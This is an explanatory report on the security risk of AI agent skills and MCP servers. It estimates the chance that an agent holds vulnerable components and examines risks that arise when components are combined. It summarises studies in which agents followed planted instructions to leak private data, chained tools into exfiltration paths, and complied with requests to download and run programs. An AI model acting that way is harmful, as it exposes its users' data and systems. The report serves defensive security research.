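| 2 | 45.4% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 41.4% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 65.6% | 9.5% |

An agent with ten components has about a 95%, 41% or 5% chance of holding at least one vulnerable component, depending on what counts as vulnerable. The 95% and 41% figures come from the same scan of skills. Excluding low-severity patterns lowers the vulnerability rate in that scan to 13.3%, which reduces the 95% figure to 76%.

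Sampling error has a much smaller effect. The recalculated interval for Liu and colleagues' corrected rate is 21.5% to 31.4%, which gives an agent with ten components a 91% to 98% chance of holding at least one vulnerable component.

The formula also gives the number of components at which an agent is more likely than not to hold at least one vulnerable one. That number is 3 if 26.1% of components are vulnerable, 13 if 5.2% are and 139 if 0.5% are.

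Multiplying the rate by the number of components gives roughly the chance of holding at least one vulnerable component when vulnerabilities are rare (10 × 0.5% = 5%). It doesn't work when they are common, because 10 × 26.1% is 261%. The product still gives the average number of vulnerable skills in a random set of ten, which is 2.6.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that the rate used is the prevalence of vulnerable components, although most audits publish a flag rate. The second is that users choose components at random, although they favour popular ones, whose rate may differ from the catalogue's. The third is that whether one component is vulnerable is independent of whether the others are.

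### False alarms add up too

A user who scans every installed component will often see a warning even if all of them are sound. SkillScan's specificity is 94.2%, so if its errors are independent, it has a 45% chance (1 − 0.942¹⁰) of flagging at least one of ten sound skills. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a specificity of about 99.5%.

These warnings are hard to interpret when malware is rare. In the invented catalogue from the section on correcting rates, 0.5% of skills are malicious and the scanner flags 6.37% of all skills. A user with ten random skills therefore has a 48% chance of seeing at least one flag but only a 4.9% chance of having at least one malicious skill. Of the users who see a flag, only about one in twelve has a correct one.

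False alarms are probably not independent. Security tools are especially likely to cause them, so a penetration tester with ten such tools could see several, while someone with ten documentation skills might see none. The share of users with at least one false alarm would then be lower than 45%, but those users would have more of them on average.

### Testing independence on repositories

Nobody has published scan results for the sets of components that individual users install. The nearest substitute is data on repositories that hold several skills. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a Skills.sh repository as flagged if at least one of its skills was flagged. They found 12,004 flagged skills among 62,219, and 3,878 flagged repositories among 8,451.

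That is an average of 7.4 skills per repository. If every repository had the average number of skills and flags were independent, the share of flagged repositories would be:

1 − (1 − 0.1929)^7.36 = 79%

The measured share was 45.89%. The paper also has counts for popular repositories, which allow the same calculation:

| Repositories on Skills.sh | Skills per repository | Skills flagged | Repositories flagged if independent | Repositories actually flagged |
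|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.4 | 19.29% | 79% | 45.89% |
| Over 1,000 stars | 14.6 | 21.44% | 97% | 50.76% |
| Over 1,000 installs | 4.4 | 16.16% | 54% | 61.40% |

In the last row, the observed rate is instead higher than predicted, probably because the row's two counts cover different skills. The 755 skills each have over 1,000 installs, but their repositories may also contain less popular skills, and a flag on any of those would count as a flag on the repository. The average of 4.4 skills per repository would then be too low, which would make the prediction too low as well.

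One possible reason for the large gaps in the other rows is that flagged skills tend to share repositories, so fewer repositories contain any. The 12,004 flagged skills are in only 3,878 repositories, an average of about three each.

The other is that repositories differ in size. A collection of 50 skills is almost certain to contain a flagged one, but it still counts as only one flagged repository. Suppose that 83% of repositories had 2 skills and 17% had 34. The average would still be 7.4, and with fully independent flags the share of flagged repositories would be:

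0.83 × 34.9% + 0.17 × 99.9% = 45.9%

This matches the measured share without any clustering, so the published totals can't show whether flags are independent. Testing that would require the numbers of skills and flagged skills in each repository.

Even a clear answer would not apply directly to agents, because a repository reflects what one author or team wrote, whereas a user can take one skill from a large collection and others from elsewhere. The repository rate also counts a repository as flagged if a single scanner flags any of its skills. With seven skills and three scanners, a repository has up to 21 chances to be flagged. Holzbauer and colleagues warn that combining results in this way may overstate how many repositories are malicious.

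### A model for flaws that occur together

Vulnerable components probably cluster to some degree in what users install. People often take several skills from the same author, and authors repeat their habits. Skills by different authors can also share a flaw, because developers reuse skills by copying folders. As a result, *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories, contains only 1,877,981 distinct files. Clustering can also arise because some users check each component before installing it, while others install whatever a search returns.

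The beta-binomial model is a standard way to allow for correlation between an agent's components. It gives each agent its own rate of vulnerable components, which varies around the average p. The correlation ρ sets how much the rates vary. At ρ = 0, every agent has the same rate and the components are independent. At ρ = 1, either all or none of an agent's components are vulnerable.

The rates follow a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b:

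a + b = 1/ρ − 1

a = p × (a + b)

b = (1 − p) × (a + b)

For p = 26.1% and ρ = 0.2, a + b is 4, so a is 1.044 and b is 2.956. The chance that all five components are sound is:

(2.956 / 4) × (3.956 / 5) × (4.956 / 6) × (5.956 / 7) × (6.956 / 8) = 0.357

The agent therefore has about a 64% chance of holding at least one vulnerable component, compared with 78% under independence. The chance is lower because each sound component makes it more likely that the agent has a low vulnerability rate. The first component is sound with probability 73.9%. If all earlier components are sound, this probability rises to 79.1% for the second and 87.0% for the fifth. If the first component is vulnerable, the chance that the second is too rises from 26.1% to 41%.

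The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for installed components. Other values give these results, still with p = 26.1%:

| Correlation | At least one in five | At least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 63% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |

The repository data suggest a rough range for the correlation. If all repositories were the same size, a correlation of a little over 0.4 would explain the measured 45.89%. If their sizes varied as in the example above, the correlation would be zero. A value of 0.2 is well within that range, but the data give no reason to prefer it to other values in the range.

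Correlation concentrates vulnerable components in fewer agents without changing the average number per agent, which is 1.3 in a set of five. With a correlation of 0.2, agents that hold any vulnerable component hold 2.0 on average, compared with 1.7 under independence.

In most of these cases, the definition of "vulnerable" still affects the result more than the correlation between components does. Even with a correlation of 0.4, an agent with ten components has a 63% chance of holding at least one with a vulnerability pattern of any severity. If the components are independent, its chance of holding at least one with a high-severity pattern is 41%.

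### How many components people install

The result for ten components is striking, but there is little evidence on how many a typical user has. The best counts come from software projects that keep skills in their repositories for all contributors to use. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 601 skills in 158 such repositories in February 2026, with a mean of 3.8 per repository, a median of 2 and a maximum of 28.

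*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an experiment on how agents choose skills, takes its set sizes from another collection of repositories. A quarter of those repositories had only one skill, and three quarters had six or fewer. The collection excludes repositories with more than 18 skills, so it understates the largest sets.

For an agent with the median of two skills, the formula gives a 45% chance that at least one skill has a vulnerability pattern of any kind, and a 10% chance that at least one has a high-severity pattern. As the number of skills rises from one to six, the chance rises from 26% to 84% for any pattern and from 5% to 27% for high severity. Using the average number of skills instead of the median would overstate the share of affected projects, because a few large skill sets pull the average up, as in the repository example.

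These counts may not reflect how many skills catalogue users have. A project's skills may all come from its own developers, and a user may have personal skills that aren't in any repository. People who run OpenClaw as a personal assistant could also install far more skills than a software project keeps.

The only available figures on MCP server use come from a vendor. *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, a forum summary by nhi-mgmt-group of an article by the security company Clutch Security, reports that 15.28% of employees in an average organisation of 10,000 people run MCP servers, with about two servers each. With two servers, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 14% at the 7.2% rate from Hasan and colleagues and 98% at the 86.0% rate from Kumar and colleagues.

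### From a vulnerable component to actual harm

An agent can hold a vulnerable component for a long time without any harm to its user. An estimate of successful attacks, such as Pynt's figure for ten plugins in VentureBeat's *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, therefore needs more than a prevalence rate. For one component over a fixed period, such as a month, the chance of harm from an attack is the product of four probabilities:

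1. The component is vulnerable.
2. The agent loads it, given that it is vulnerable.
3. An attacker can reach it, given that the agent loads it.
4. The attack succeeds, given that the attacker can reach it.

The conditions matter because the steps are not independent. For example, whoever writes a malicious skill also writes the description that the agent uses to decide whether to load it.

Researchers have measured prevalence many times and have also measured loading, but not the loading of vulnerable components in ordinary use. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 tasks, along with the skills that each task needed. Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that the agents loaded from 73.6% to 27.4%, and in 51.6% of runs with the extra skills, they loaded none at all. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, the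 share fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

The agents loaded unneeded skills in only 2.32% of the runs analysed, so a vulnerable skill may stay unused until the user asks for something related to it.

Loading rates vary a lot between tests. In *mimeo* (2026), agents loaded an installed skill in 5 of 16 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested agents without telling them to use skills. On one benchmark, they loaded the original skill in none of 75 episodes. On another, they loaded the original in 21 of 120 episodes and a skill from a different optimisation method in 79. The paper attributes most of this variation to the skills' descriptions. An attacker could therefore get a malicious skill loaded more often than an average skill by giving it an appealing description.

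These rates are for single tasks, and the risk accumulates over repeated tasks as it does over installs. If an agent loaded a skill in only 3% of tasks, independently each time, it would have a 78% chance of loading it at least once in 50 tasks.

How often an attacker can reach a vulnerable component depends on the kind of vulnerability. Someone who writes a malicious skill reaches the user's computer as soon as the agent loads the skill. For other vulnerabilities, an attacker first needs a way to reach the component, such as a file that the agent reads.

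No study described so far measures this step for the components people have installed, but two give partial figures. Padilla found that 22.8% of live MCP servers in one scan offered tools to anyone without credentials. Holzbauer and colleagues found that an attacker could use abandoned repositories to take over 77 of the 79,735 Skills.sh entries they indexed, or about 0.1%. That is a minimum, because they tested only repositories with at least five stars. Neither figure is limited to vulnerable components that an agent has loaded.

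*SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether attacks succeed. The researchers used a language model to write hostile requests for agents running 100 popular ClawHub skills, without changing the skills. The model revised each request for up to five rounds and found a successful attack for 9% to 26% of the skills, depending on which of ten models ran the agent. A single, openly malicious request worked for at most 4%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out or attempted a harmful action, so some successes may have caused no damage.

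This rate can't be used for the fourth step in the chain without adjustment. The attacker in the test could type requests directly to the agent, which most real attackers can't do. The rate also covers all 100 skills, including any without an exploitable flaw, so it already reflects how common such flaws are. Multiplying it by a prevalence rate would count prevalence twice.

Since two of the four steps lack suitable measurements, any complete calculation has to include guesses. In this example, only the 26.1% is a measured rate. The 0.5% is the round figure from before, and the other three probabilities are invented:

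| | Any pattern | Confirmed malware |
|---|---|---|
| Component is vulnerable | 26.1% | 0.5% |
| Agent loads it | 50% | 50% |
| Attacker can reach it | 2% | 100% |
| Attack succeeds | 20% | 50% |
| Harm from one component | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Harm from at least one of ten | 0.5% | 1.2% |

With these numbers, ten components are almost certain to include at least one with a vulnerable pattern and unlikely to include malware. Yet malware is more than twice as likely to cause harm, because its author doesn't need a separate way in. Different guesses could reverse that order, so a higher chance of holding a vulnerable component doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of harm.

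The calculation multiplies the four probabilities for each component, then combines the results for all ten components. Multiplying the 95% by the later probabilities instead would give only 0.2%, because that treats an agent with several vulnerable components as if it had one.

Some harm falls outside this chain. An installed skill's name and description could affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent never loads the skill. Lee and colleagues plan to test this by checking whether a skill's presence makes an agent do things the user didn't ask for, such as running a project's tests.

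Harm can also occur without an attacker. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested the 473 most downloaded skills in one ClawHub dataset. For each skill, a language model proposed two to five harmful actions, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. The researchers then searched for ordinary-looking settings, notes and tasks that would lead an agent to take the action without being told to. They used simulated tools, so nothing dangerous happened.

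They found such a configuration for 39.2% of the 1,590 actions, and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. The rate for skills is higher partly because a skill has 3.4 actions on average, and any of them can fail. The formula for independent events, applied to that average, would predict about 81%.

The search tried up to 125 configurations and stopped at the first one that led to the harmful action, so 75.1% is the share of skills for which it found at least one dangerous configuration. The researchers generated the configurations instead of collecting them from real agents, so we don't know how many users have a dangerous one.

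## Risk that arises only when components are combined

An agent can be at risk even if none of its components is vulnerable on its own, because some risks arise only when two or more components are available to the same agent. The probability that an agent has at least one vulnerable component excludes these risks, since it is based only on vulnerabilities within individual components. A scanner that inspects components one at a time will also miss them, however accurate it is.

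### Two components that pass alone

Suppose a user installs two skills by different authors. One summarises documents it reads on the user's computer, and the other posts updates to a public web page. The catalogue forbids any skill that can both read files and send data over the network, because such a skill could leak private files. Each of these skills does only one of the two, so both pass.

An agent with both skills could copy a confidential document into a public update. This might happen because the user worded a request badly, the model made a mistake, or a document contained an attacker's instruction. Neither skill contains an error that a scanner could report.

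*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by describing a skill as a set of capabilities. It lists everything the skill could do as ordered sequences that use each capability at most once. The file reader has one sequence (read) and the network sender has one (send). Together they have four: read, send, read then send, and send then read. The leak is "read then send", which neither skill has alone.

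The list of capability sequences for two combined skills always includes every sequence on each skill's own list. Under the one-way safety theorem, if every sequence on the combined list is safe, each skill must be safe, but two safe skills can still form an unsafe combination. The number of new sequences also grows quickly. Two skills with two capabilities each, and none in common, have 4 sequences apiece, while their combination has 64, of which 56 are new.

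The theorem depends on the assumption that combining skills only adds possibilities, but in practice a component can also remove some. For example, adding a skill that makes the agent ask for approval before sending anything could make an unsafe set safe. The theorem also doesn't establish how many of the new sequences are harmful or how often agents carry them out.

### Testing the union of capabilities

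Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how many pairs of skills have this problem. Their tool, SkillReact, looks for eight capabilities in each skill's code and instructions. It then takes the union of the capabilities in an installed set, meaning everything that at least one of the skills can do, and tests it against ten forbidden patterns. The last column of the table shows how many of 20 sampled flags a human reviewer judged to be real risks:

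| Pattern | Capabilities required | Pairs flagged | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, connect out | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 of 20 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, connect out | 2,968 | 3 of 20 |
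| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 of 20 |
| Dropper | Connect out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, connect out, start programs | 779 | 2 of 20 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 of 20 |

The patterns require only capabilities, despite their alarming names. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 869 (57.2%) matched at least one pattern on their own. The other 651 matched none and form 211,575 possible pairs. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%).

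The number of flagged pairs is large because each file reader forms a flagged pair with each network sender. The published counts fit 159 file readers and 212 network senders, since 159 × 212 = 33,708. If SkillReact wrongly labelled one more passing skill as a file reader, that single error could add 212 flagged pairs.

The 22.25% also depends on how strict the test for single skills is. All 1,520 skills form 1,154,440 pairs, and the 47,075 flagged pairs are 4.1% of them. In 82% of all pairs, at least one skill had already failed alone. A looser test would let more skills through and leave more risks to appear in combination. The rate also depends on the choice of patterns, and without the data exfiltration pattern it would be 12.5% for the same 651 skills.

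Wang and colleagues suggest running the check whenever a user installs a skill. It would block the installation if the new skill completed a critical pattern and warn the user if the pattern was less serious. But the check reacts only to patterns that the installed set doesn't already match, so it would give fewer warnings as the set grew. There is an 82% chance that at least one of two skills chosen at random from the 1,520 matches a pattern on its own. Once a user had installed such a skill, the check would not flag later skills that create the same risk. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second report, which lists every installed skill that forms a risky pair with the new one.

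### How many flagged pairs are real risks

SkillReact finds capabilities by matching text, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" can make it record credential access. On 50 skills, its labels agreed only slightly with those of a language model (average kappa 0.17). For file reading, which is part of the most common pattern, kappa was 0.03, hardly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues sampled 20 flags for each pattern to estimate how many were correct. Two language models assessed each flag, and a person made the final decision. A flag counted as correct if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible. The reviewer accepted 39 of the 200. After weighting by how common each pattern is, an estimated 18.2% of flags were correct, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

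The 18.2% is the share of flags that are real, and a pair can have several flags. The 47,075 flagged pairs have 78,878 flags between them, of which about 14,400 would be real. Every risky pair has at least one real flag, so at most 14,400 pairs, or 6.8% of the 211,575, would be risky. Wang and colleagues estimate 4.05%, assuming that the 18.2% applies to pairs as well as to flags.

The paper does not give a lower limit, but one follows from its counts. If a quarter of the environment exfiltration flags are real, as in the sample, that pattern alone accounts for about 4,450 risky pairs, or 2.1% of all pairs. The sample therefore suggests that between 2.1% and 6.8% of pairs are risky.

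Sampling error widens this range. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all flags, but its rate is based on a sample of 20, of which 2 were real. One more real flag in that sample would have raised the overall rate from 18.2% to 20.3%. The reviewer could also see both models' verdicts before deciding, and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdicts may have influenced the result, and recommend adding a second reviewer who can't see them.

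### What live models did with risky pairs

A real flag means an agent has what it needs to cause harm. To test whether agents would do so, Wang and colleagues gave Claude models the instructions of two skills that together match the dropper pattern. They switched off permission checks and directly asked the models to download and run a program.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to comply in all 39 trials, which covered 13 pairs. It issued commands to download and run the program in 36 trials, and only to download it in the other 3. The researchers repeated the test on three pairs, with nine trials per model and stricter isolation from other settings. Haiku 4.5 complied fully in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The researchers recorded the commands the models issued, but not whether any program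 ran.

These trials can't show whether the pair of skills made any difference, because the request itself was harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. Six models from other developers each answered three times:

| Installed skills | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the pair | 12 of 18 |
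| Second skill of the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills installed, and it was no higher with the risky pair than with two unrelated skills. The extra text may have made the harmful request look out of place, but 18 answers per row are too few to explain the difference. The models in the control also had no tools, so they could only write a reply. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the result applies to Haiku 4.5.

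The control shows that a static count of risky pairs can't substitute for a rate of harm. A pair can match a forbidden pattern without making the agent more likely to carry it out. One reason is that many agents don't need skills to read files or run commands. In the Claude trials, the agent had its own tools for both. Skills mostly give such an agent new instructions, so the union of their capabilities may add little to what it could already do. An MCP server can give an agent new access, for example to a mailbox, so the union is more informative for servers.

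The control also tested only users who openly ask for something harmful. In the opening example, the request is harmless and the damage comes from a mistake or from hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues tested hidden instructions in a smaller experiment that used short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. None of the 27 trials with hidden instructions led to a harmful attempt, compared with 17 of the 54 trials in which the user asked directly or indirectly.

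### Three roles among MCP servers

Hidden instructions are the subject of the largest count for MCP servers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied data theft in which every server is legitimate and the attacker only controls some text that the agent will read. Such a theft needs tools in three roles:

- Taking in outside content, such as web pages, emails or forum posts.
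- Collecting private data, such as local files or chat histories.
- Disclosing data, by sending or publishing text where the attacker can read it.

The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two catalogues and a community list. They included only servers that they could start directly from a standard package. A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, which left 5,666 (46%) that might fill a role. The researchers then had an agent use these tools, and three reviewers checked the records. This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7%, on 370 servers:

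| Role | Tools | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 487 | 128 | 9.4% |
| Collects private data | 406 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Discloses data | 190 | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one role | 1,062 | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three roles | 2 | 2 | 0.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the 27.2% as servers with at least one exploitable tool. A tool can count as exploitable without having a flaw, since an email tool that sends email fills the third role by working correctly. Only two servers could support the whole theft alone, so an audit for complete chains inside single servers would pass nearly all of them.

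The counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts or access tokens that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably. The researchers would not have counted a tool they couldn't get to work, even if it works for its users.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents would connect the roles. They built ten chains of three popular tools, nine of them across different servers, and tried each chain ten times with planted outside content. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36% of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined tools for reading web pages, looking up work plans and naming music collections. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to connect tools with unrelated purposes.

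The choice of model mattered even more. When one chain was tested across five client programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 trials and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked none in 75 trials each. The researchers had turned on automatic execution, so no user could stop a transfer. The trials also began with the planted content already in place, so they don't measure how often users come across such content.

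According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the security vendor Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Noma found that half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The nearest equivalent in the census by Zhao and colleagues is much lower, at 2 of the 96 servers that can disclose data (2%).

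Differences in method could explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues counted a role only after seeing a tool perform it, while Noma may have relied on what servers are designed to do. The article doesn't explain Noma's method. It also doesn't give the share of servers that can communicate externally, so readers can't convert Noma's figure into a share of all servers. *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports another Noma figure, that 76% of the MCP servers in organisations have high-risk capabilities. This figure also counts what servers can do, and its most common category is simply changing state or data.

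### How quickly a set collects all three roles

A simple model shows why small sets can be harmless and larger ones rarely are. Suppose that 30% of components can take in outside content, 30% can collect private data and 30% can disclose data, independently of one another. None of the components has a flaw. The chance that a set of n components contains at least one for a given role is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that it covers all three roles is:

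(1 − 0.7ⁿ)³

For five components, 0.7⁵ is 0.168, and (1 − 0.168)³ is 0.58. Some of these sets contain a single component with all three roles, which a scan of individual components could find. The chance of at least one such component is 1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ, because 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The remaining sets have the three roles only in combination:

| Components | All three roles present | One component has all three | Only in combination |
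|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 45% |
| 10 | 92% | 24% | 68% |

If a user removed every component that has all three roles alone, most sets of ten would still cover the roles between them.

The 30% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With the shares from the census (9.4%, 11.4% and 7.1%), the chance of covering all three roles is about 5% for five servers and 23% for ten. Whether the roles tend to occur in the same component matters less. If each component could have at most one role, still at 30% each, the chance would be 0% for one component, 53% for five and 92% for ten.

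The model also assumes that users choose components at random. Someone who sets up an agent for office work may well choose a web browser, a file reader and an email tool because they complement one another. That user has all three roles after three installs, while the model puts the chance of this at only 28%.

### Pynt's series for 281 servers

The best-known figures on combined MCP servers come from the security company Pynt, which examined 281 popular MCP setups for two traits (Pynt, 2025). Of these, 72% had a sensitive capability, ranging from basic file operations to access to cloud services, and 13% took in content from untrusted sources. Pynt classified a setup as high-risk if it had both traits, as 9% did. The high-risk share rose to 36% for systems with two servers, 52% for three and 92% for ten.

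If a set of servers were high-risk only when it contained a server that was high-risk on its own, the at-least-one formula would give 17% for two servers, 25% for three and 61% for ten. Pynt's figures are higher because a set also counts as high-risk if one server takes in untrusted content and another has a sensitive capability. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news article about the research, notes that Pynt did not disclose how it calculated these figures.

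A formula like the one for three roles can be used to test the figures. A set is high-risk unless it lacks one of the two traits, so for n servers chosen independently:

chance of high risk = 1 − (share without a sensitive capability)ⁿ − (share without untrusted input)ⁿ + (share with neither)ⁿ

Pynt's wording suggests that the 9% of setups with both traits are part of the 72% and the 13%. In that case, 28% have no sensitive capability, 87% take in no untrusted content and 24% have neither trait. This gives 22% for two servers, well below Pynt's 36%. But suppose the three percentages describe separate groups: 72% with only a sensitive capability, 13% with only untrusted input and 9% with both. The shares in the formula are then 19%, 78% and 6%, and the results match the whole published series:

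| Servers | Pynt's figure | From the 9% alone | Overlapping groups | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Such a close match suggests that Pynt calculated the series from its results for single servers. But Pynt says that 52% of systems with three servers "were found to be at high risk", which sounds like a count of real systems. If Pynt did use separate groups in the calculation, 22% of the setups take in untrusted content, not 13%. If the groups overlap, as the wording suggests, the figures for combinations are too high.

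Under the separate-groups reading, 81% of servers have a sensitive capability, so almost any set of several servers includes one. The 92% is therefore close to the chance that at least one of ten servers takes in untrusted content, for example by reading email or web pages. The three-role model also gives 92% for ten components, but this is a coincidence.

Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels the 9%, 52% and 92% as "high-risk", which fits Pynt's definition, but none of these percentages is the chance of an attack. VentureBeat restated the 92% as a probability of exploitation. Pynt's own texts encouraged this reading. Its press release gives a single server a "9% exploitation risk", and its *State of MCP Security* says that ten plugins push the exploitation risk to 92%. Pynt demonstrated attacks on some real setups, including one in which an email led an agent to run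 code. These attacks show that a high-risk combination can be exploited, but not how often that happens.

### From available paths to harmful ones

An agent with all the necessary components still has to use them in a harmful order. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, call such an order a path and define its risk as a product:

path risk = chance that the agent follows the path × chance of harm once it does

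If an agent passed text from the file reader to the network sender in 2% of tasks, and half of those transfers leaked something private, the path risk would be 1% per task. Xie and colleagues extend this to a whole set of skills. With N possible paths and an average path risk of r, the chance that at least one causes harm is:

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

This is the at-least-one formula applied to paths instead of components, and the number of paths grows much faster than the number of components. Ten skills form 90 ordered pairs, and twenty form 380. If the average path risk were 0.1%, the chance of harm would be 9% with ten skills and 32% with twenty.

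Xie and colleagues call the formula an approximation and do not claim that real failures are independent. The formula can also exaggerate the effect of adding skills. If an agent follows only one path per task, each path becomes less likely as the number of paths grows. If all paths were equally harmful once followed, adding more would not change the risk per task.

To measure path risk, Xie and colleagues built 150 test cases, each with one skill that finds something, such as a file or a device, and another that can change it. Nine models attempted each case five times under each condition:

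| Condition | Average rate of harm | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% | 0% |
| Changing skill only | 1.4% | 0.7% to 1.7% |
| Both skills, neutral request | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Both skills, explicit request | 35.9% | 0.7% to 92.5% |

The contrast between one skill and two results partly from the test's design. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target with the first skill and then changed that same target with the second, which is hardly possible with one skill. The differences between models are more informative. With a neutral request, Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in none of the trials, GPT-5.4 in 4.4%, and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%.

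These results are compatible with the SkillReact control, where adding a pair of skills made no difference because the models could accept the harmful request without any. In these results, the harmful action needed both skills.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether one skill's output can make an agent too trusting. They asked five models to install harmful skills in 401 trials per model. On average, the models did so in 1.1% of trials, but in 83.9% when a security-review skill had first endorsed the installation. The researchers treat the security-review skill as harmless because it installs nothing itself. But it made an error in endorsing a harmful skill, so this result could also count as a flaw in a single component.

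In a third test, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases. They approved 15.7% when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had supplied a strong but non-binding assessment. More than half of the total increase appeared with the task description alone, so combining skills can explain only part of it.

Xie and colleagues designed their cases to contain a harmful path, while Zhou and colleagues also tried pairs of public skills chosen at random. They drew on 4,000 skills from SkillHub and ClawHub and looked for eight kinds of harm, such as stolen credentials or damaged files. For each kind, they ran 70 unmodified pairs with an ordinary, harmless request:

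| How the researchers chose the pairs | Pairs that caused the harm |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.1% |
| By similarity to the harmful goal | 7.1% |
| By matching the capabilities it requires | 17.0% |

Pairs selected because their capabilities best matched the harm in question were more than five times as likely to cause harm as random pairs, but 83% of them still did not. A user's own choices probably fall between the first and last rows, because people pick skills that work well together but don't aim for harm. The comparison covers only pairs, so it doesn't show how often the same agent would have caused the harm with one skill or none.

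Both teams ran their tests in closed environments. Xie and colleagues recorded simulated side effects, such as a changed setting on an imaginary device. They acknowledge that their environment lacks the variety of real catalogues and the policies of real agents. An agent that asks for approval before sending data could stop many of the harmful paths that succeeded in the tests. But the tests could also understate the risk, because a test usually lasts for one task, while an installed pair of tools stays available for months and may process many documents that the user didn't write.
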